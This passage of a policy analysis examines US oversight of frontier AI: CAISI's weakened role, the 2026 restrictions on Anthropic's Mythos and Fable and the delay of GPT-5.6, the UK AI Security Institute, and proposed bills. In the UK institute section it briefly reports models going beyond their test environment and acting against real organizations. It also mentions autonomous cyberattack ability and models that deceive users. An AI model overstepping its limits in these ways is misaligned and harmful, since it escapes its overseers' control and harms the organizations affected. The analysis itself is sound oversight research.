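The sharing of assessments is uncertain under the June executive order. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, noted in a letter that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share them with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). When the White House finalized the voluntary tests in August, an official gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026).

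Security clearances are another barrier. A Commerce Department tester with a Top Secret clearance would generally still need separate approval from the Energy Department to see nuclear weapons data, and the intelligence agencies control access to their own programs. A 30-day review is too short to obtain these approvals.

A single body would not remove conflicts between missions, because CAISI already has one. NIST's slides list five focus areas for the center. Two concern the spread of American AI at home and abroad, one is tracking competition with China, and the others are secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. A center that must promote a product and also look for reasons to delay it has the same difficulty as the Energy Department has with its Genesis partners.

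### The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The government's handling of three models in 2026 is the best available test of how these arrangements work under pressure. According to IFP, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. The administration later restricted Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, and delayed OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6.

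| | Mythos and Fable | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | The NSA was using Mythos by April; CISA lacked it weeks after release | A small group of OpenAI's partners |
| Known government testers | CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute | The UK's AI Security Institute |
| Formal decision | Commerce Department export controls, June 12 | OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, late June |
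| Outcome | Anthropic withdrew the models; the administration later lifted the controls | Broad release in July, after the administration agreed |

CISA and the NSA were both founding members of the TRAINS Taskforce, but the NSA had access to Mythos and CISA did not, so membership did not guarantee access. The taskforce exists to test models, but CISA also needed Mythos to help hospitals and power companies find their own weaknesses. No central body had the job of deciding which agencies should get a model first for that purpose.

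Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have run its own evaluation days before the Anthropic models went offline, and that its director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the models' technical abilities. But this testing seems to have had little influence. The Commerce Department made the formal decision and issued the controls, but Transformer describes the outcome as a contest among people with access to Trump. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and David Sacks, Trump's former lead adviser on AI, took part. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently mattered less.

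Transformer also cites a Politico list of seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, none of whom worked at CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, so the center had some part in what came next. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

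These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and people who lost an argument may exaggerate how little anyone listened to the experts. Still, it is hard to blame scattered agencies, because CAISI and the office that issued the export controls are in the same department and answer to the same secretary. Being in the same department did not give the tests weight in the decision, because no law required anyone to consider them.

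LawAI takes no position on whether restricting Fable was wise, but it objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise and used powers that Congress had not designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the company. Export control staff know how to restrict the movement of goods and technology, but they had no established procedure for weighing a model's test results, hearing the developer's reply and stating what would get the restriction lifted.

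### How CAISI lost influence

The center had already lost some of its independence before the June decisions. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Burns had gained the experience that qualified him to judge frontier models at a company the administration was fighting, as many other candidates would have. Fall left in July and NIST's director took over temporarily, becoming the center's third leader in about four months.

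In May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The reported reason was national security. Budd's letter cites a June 9 Wall Street Journal article headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow".

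The concern has some basis, since an attacker could learn from a detailed report on a model's hacking ability which model to use and which safeguards fail. But that is a better reason to remove dangerous details, as developers and the British institute already do, than to withhold whole reports. CAISI can still publish on Chinese models, even ones that anyone can download and misuse, so the restriction falls mainly on American models, which the administration has a commercial interest in promoting.

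Budd, whose party controls the White House, asked the administration on June 26 to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe products. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. Jake Taylor, who set up the center at NIST and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, also favors openness. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he called for standardized testing tools and safety benchmarks that are public and interpretable, because the capacity to check AI systems is growing more slowly than their abilities.

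Publication affects CAISI's influence as well as its science. If CAISI reports only to officials, they can ignore an inconvenient result without consequence. An official who overrules a published finding has to explain the decision to Congress, the press and the company's competitors. CAISI has no legal power, so publishing was one of the few ways it could put pressure on anyone.

### The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

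The British government set up its institute in 2023 to study frontier models, and that remains its main job. Transformer reports that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The British institute's funding is a little under $90 million a year.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | About $15 million | A little under $90 million |
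| Staff | At most about 43 on that budget | More than three times CAISI's number |
| Vulnerabilities credited in the developers' reports on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 | None | Several |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The funding gap is about twice as large as the staffing gap, so the institute may have nearly twice as much money per employee as CAISI, which can pay for computing and outside experts. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on such a center if it spent the same share of its government budget as the United Kingdom does. That figure looks too high, because American federal spending is roughly four times British government spending, and four times the institute's $90 million is $360 million. IFP may have counted the British money differently, but both figures are far above CAISI's funding.

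The developers' reports are good evidence that the institute's testers find real problems, but weaker evidence that CAISI's testers do not, because CAISI shares results with developers confidentially and companies choose what to credit. The institute has also kept publishing. In July it described how models had gone beyond their test environment and acted against real organizations, and in October it released technical guidance on gaps in how developers test models during training and evaluation, according to Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*.

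The institute also borrows expertise, but it has brought some in-house. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. An American equivalent would be a senior NSA official running CAISI. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its findings reach regulators elsewhere in government. The United States has moved in the opposite direction, giving the NSA new duties over frontier models and planning to transfer senior CAISI officials to the White House.

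The institute still cannot order a developer to do anything. Its influence depends on companies' cooperation and ministers' willingness to listen, and a new government could withdraw its support as quickly as the Trump administration withdrew CAISI's. The comparison suggests that a well-funded center with close ties to the intelligence services can find more flaws. Because most of the leading models come from American companies, it does not show how such a center would fare against a powerful domestic developer that refused its advice. It also does not separate the benefit of a single center from that of six times the money.

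### Where oversight could sit

#### A stronger CAISI within NIST

Keeping CAISI where it is would be the least disruptive choice, since it already has the agreements, the staff and developers' trust. Writing its duties into law might protect it from hostile officials and help it recruit people who want job security. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved in June, would write those duties into law and authorize $20 million a year. Transformer's sources attribute that low figure to a House rule that bars bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

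A larger draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million, more than IFP's $84 million estimate for an equipped center. The Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director under the draft, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). This would not prevent another director from being removed after four days unless Congress also limited the reasons for dismissal.

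The administration could find much of the money without Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that roughly 70% of it is flexible. Raising CAISI from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of the flexible part. The money would come from NIST's other laboratories, which include the group that runs the AI Technology Evaluation.

More money would not settle what the government can do when a model fails a test. In June, OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate models before release but have no power to block their release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop its methods together with the companies whose models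 it evaluates. The government could instead hire the talent and obtain the access it needs, which would be slower but would leave CAISI less dependent on the companies.

#### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Three bills would go further by giving the Commerce Department power over releases. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards, with audits, incident reports and risk assessments that would vary with a developer's size. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. Targeted News Service carried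 Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act the next day.

The comparison below draws on Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One Democrat leading | One Democrat leading | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
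| Control over release | Government could block dangerous models | Developer needs approval before release | Commerce Secretary could block unacceptably dangerous models |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so it leaves the most to the judgment of officials and auditors. The argument for the MONITOR Act is that it would make oversight more predictable. Developers already wait for the government's agreement in practice, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. A license would replace private pressure with published rules and a right to challenge decisions.

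The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most direct knowledge of models, because its staff would see them before companies used them, even internally. CAISI could also limit how fast a model's abilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violations would bring civil penalties.

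These designs need very different staff. If the government placed ten evaluators at each of five developers, those 50 people would cost $17.5 million a year at IFP's rate of $350,000 each. That is more than CAISI's whole 2026 budget, before it hired anyone to write standards. The other two bills would need fewer federal testers but would depend on private auditors, and the Institute for Security and Technology says no certified group of them exists yet. The institute adds that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from scratch.

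Timing is the SAFE AI Act's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Even if the bill became law on the day the new Congress convenes in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028.

Democrats will control that Congress. In October, Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Her position makes a Commerce Department regulator more likely than a move elsewhere, though any of the bills would need to become law under a president who has preferred voluntary agreements.

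#### The Energy Department

Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense departments. According to Transformer, they reason that Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may be reluctant to slow a profitable industry. The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of moving the center out of NIST, but only to another part of Commerce.

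Energy has the best practical case for taking over CAISI. Its laboratories have cleared scientists, classified computers and contracts that let them pay salaries above the federal ceiling, so a move could ease three of CAISI's worst shortages. The plan assumes that weapons scientists can spare the time and that CAISI's engineers would follow their jobs to a new department. If many of the engineers left, the center would lose much of its knowledge of frontier models. Energy also depends on AI companies for Genesis, so the move would replace Commerce's conflict of interest with a different one.

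#### The intelligence agencies

Supporters of an intelligence-led system can point out that part of it already exists. The NSA's director designates covered frontier models, and the Director of National Intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force. These agencies know what foreign hackers and weapons programs are trying to do, which a civilian tester may learn only after an attack. They can also keep dangerous results secret and move quickly.

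The plan relies on specialists whose main work is foreign intelligence and network defense. Nobody has said publicly how many of them would test models or who would take over their current work. For risks outside those fields, such as models that deceive their users, the agencies would have to compete with CAISI for machine learning researchers, who could not publish much of their work there.

#### A shared scale with one set of examiners

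*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a mix of central and divided oversight. NIST, the Energy laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for AI models, with required safeguards at each level. The plan borrows from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Independent examiners stationed inside AI companies would check the safeguards, much as Pentagon contract staff work in weapons factories.

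This arrangement would draw on each agency's expertise while giving a developer one set of rules. It would also take less of the experts' time than TRAINS, because they would mostly help write the scale and would not have to join every test. Publishing the levels within the proposal's six-month limit would be difficult because they would also cover loss of control, which still has no agreed test.
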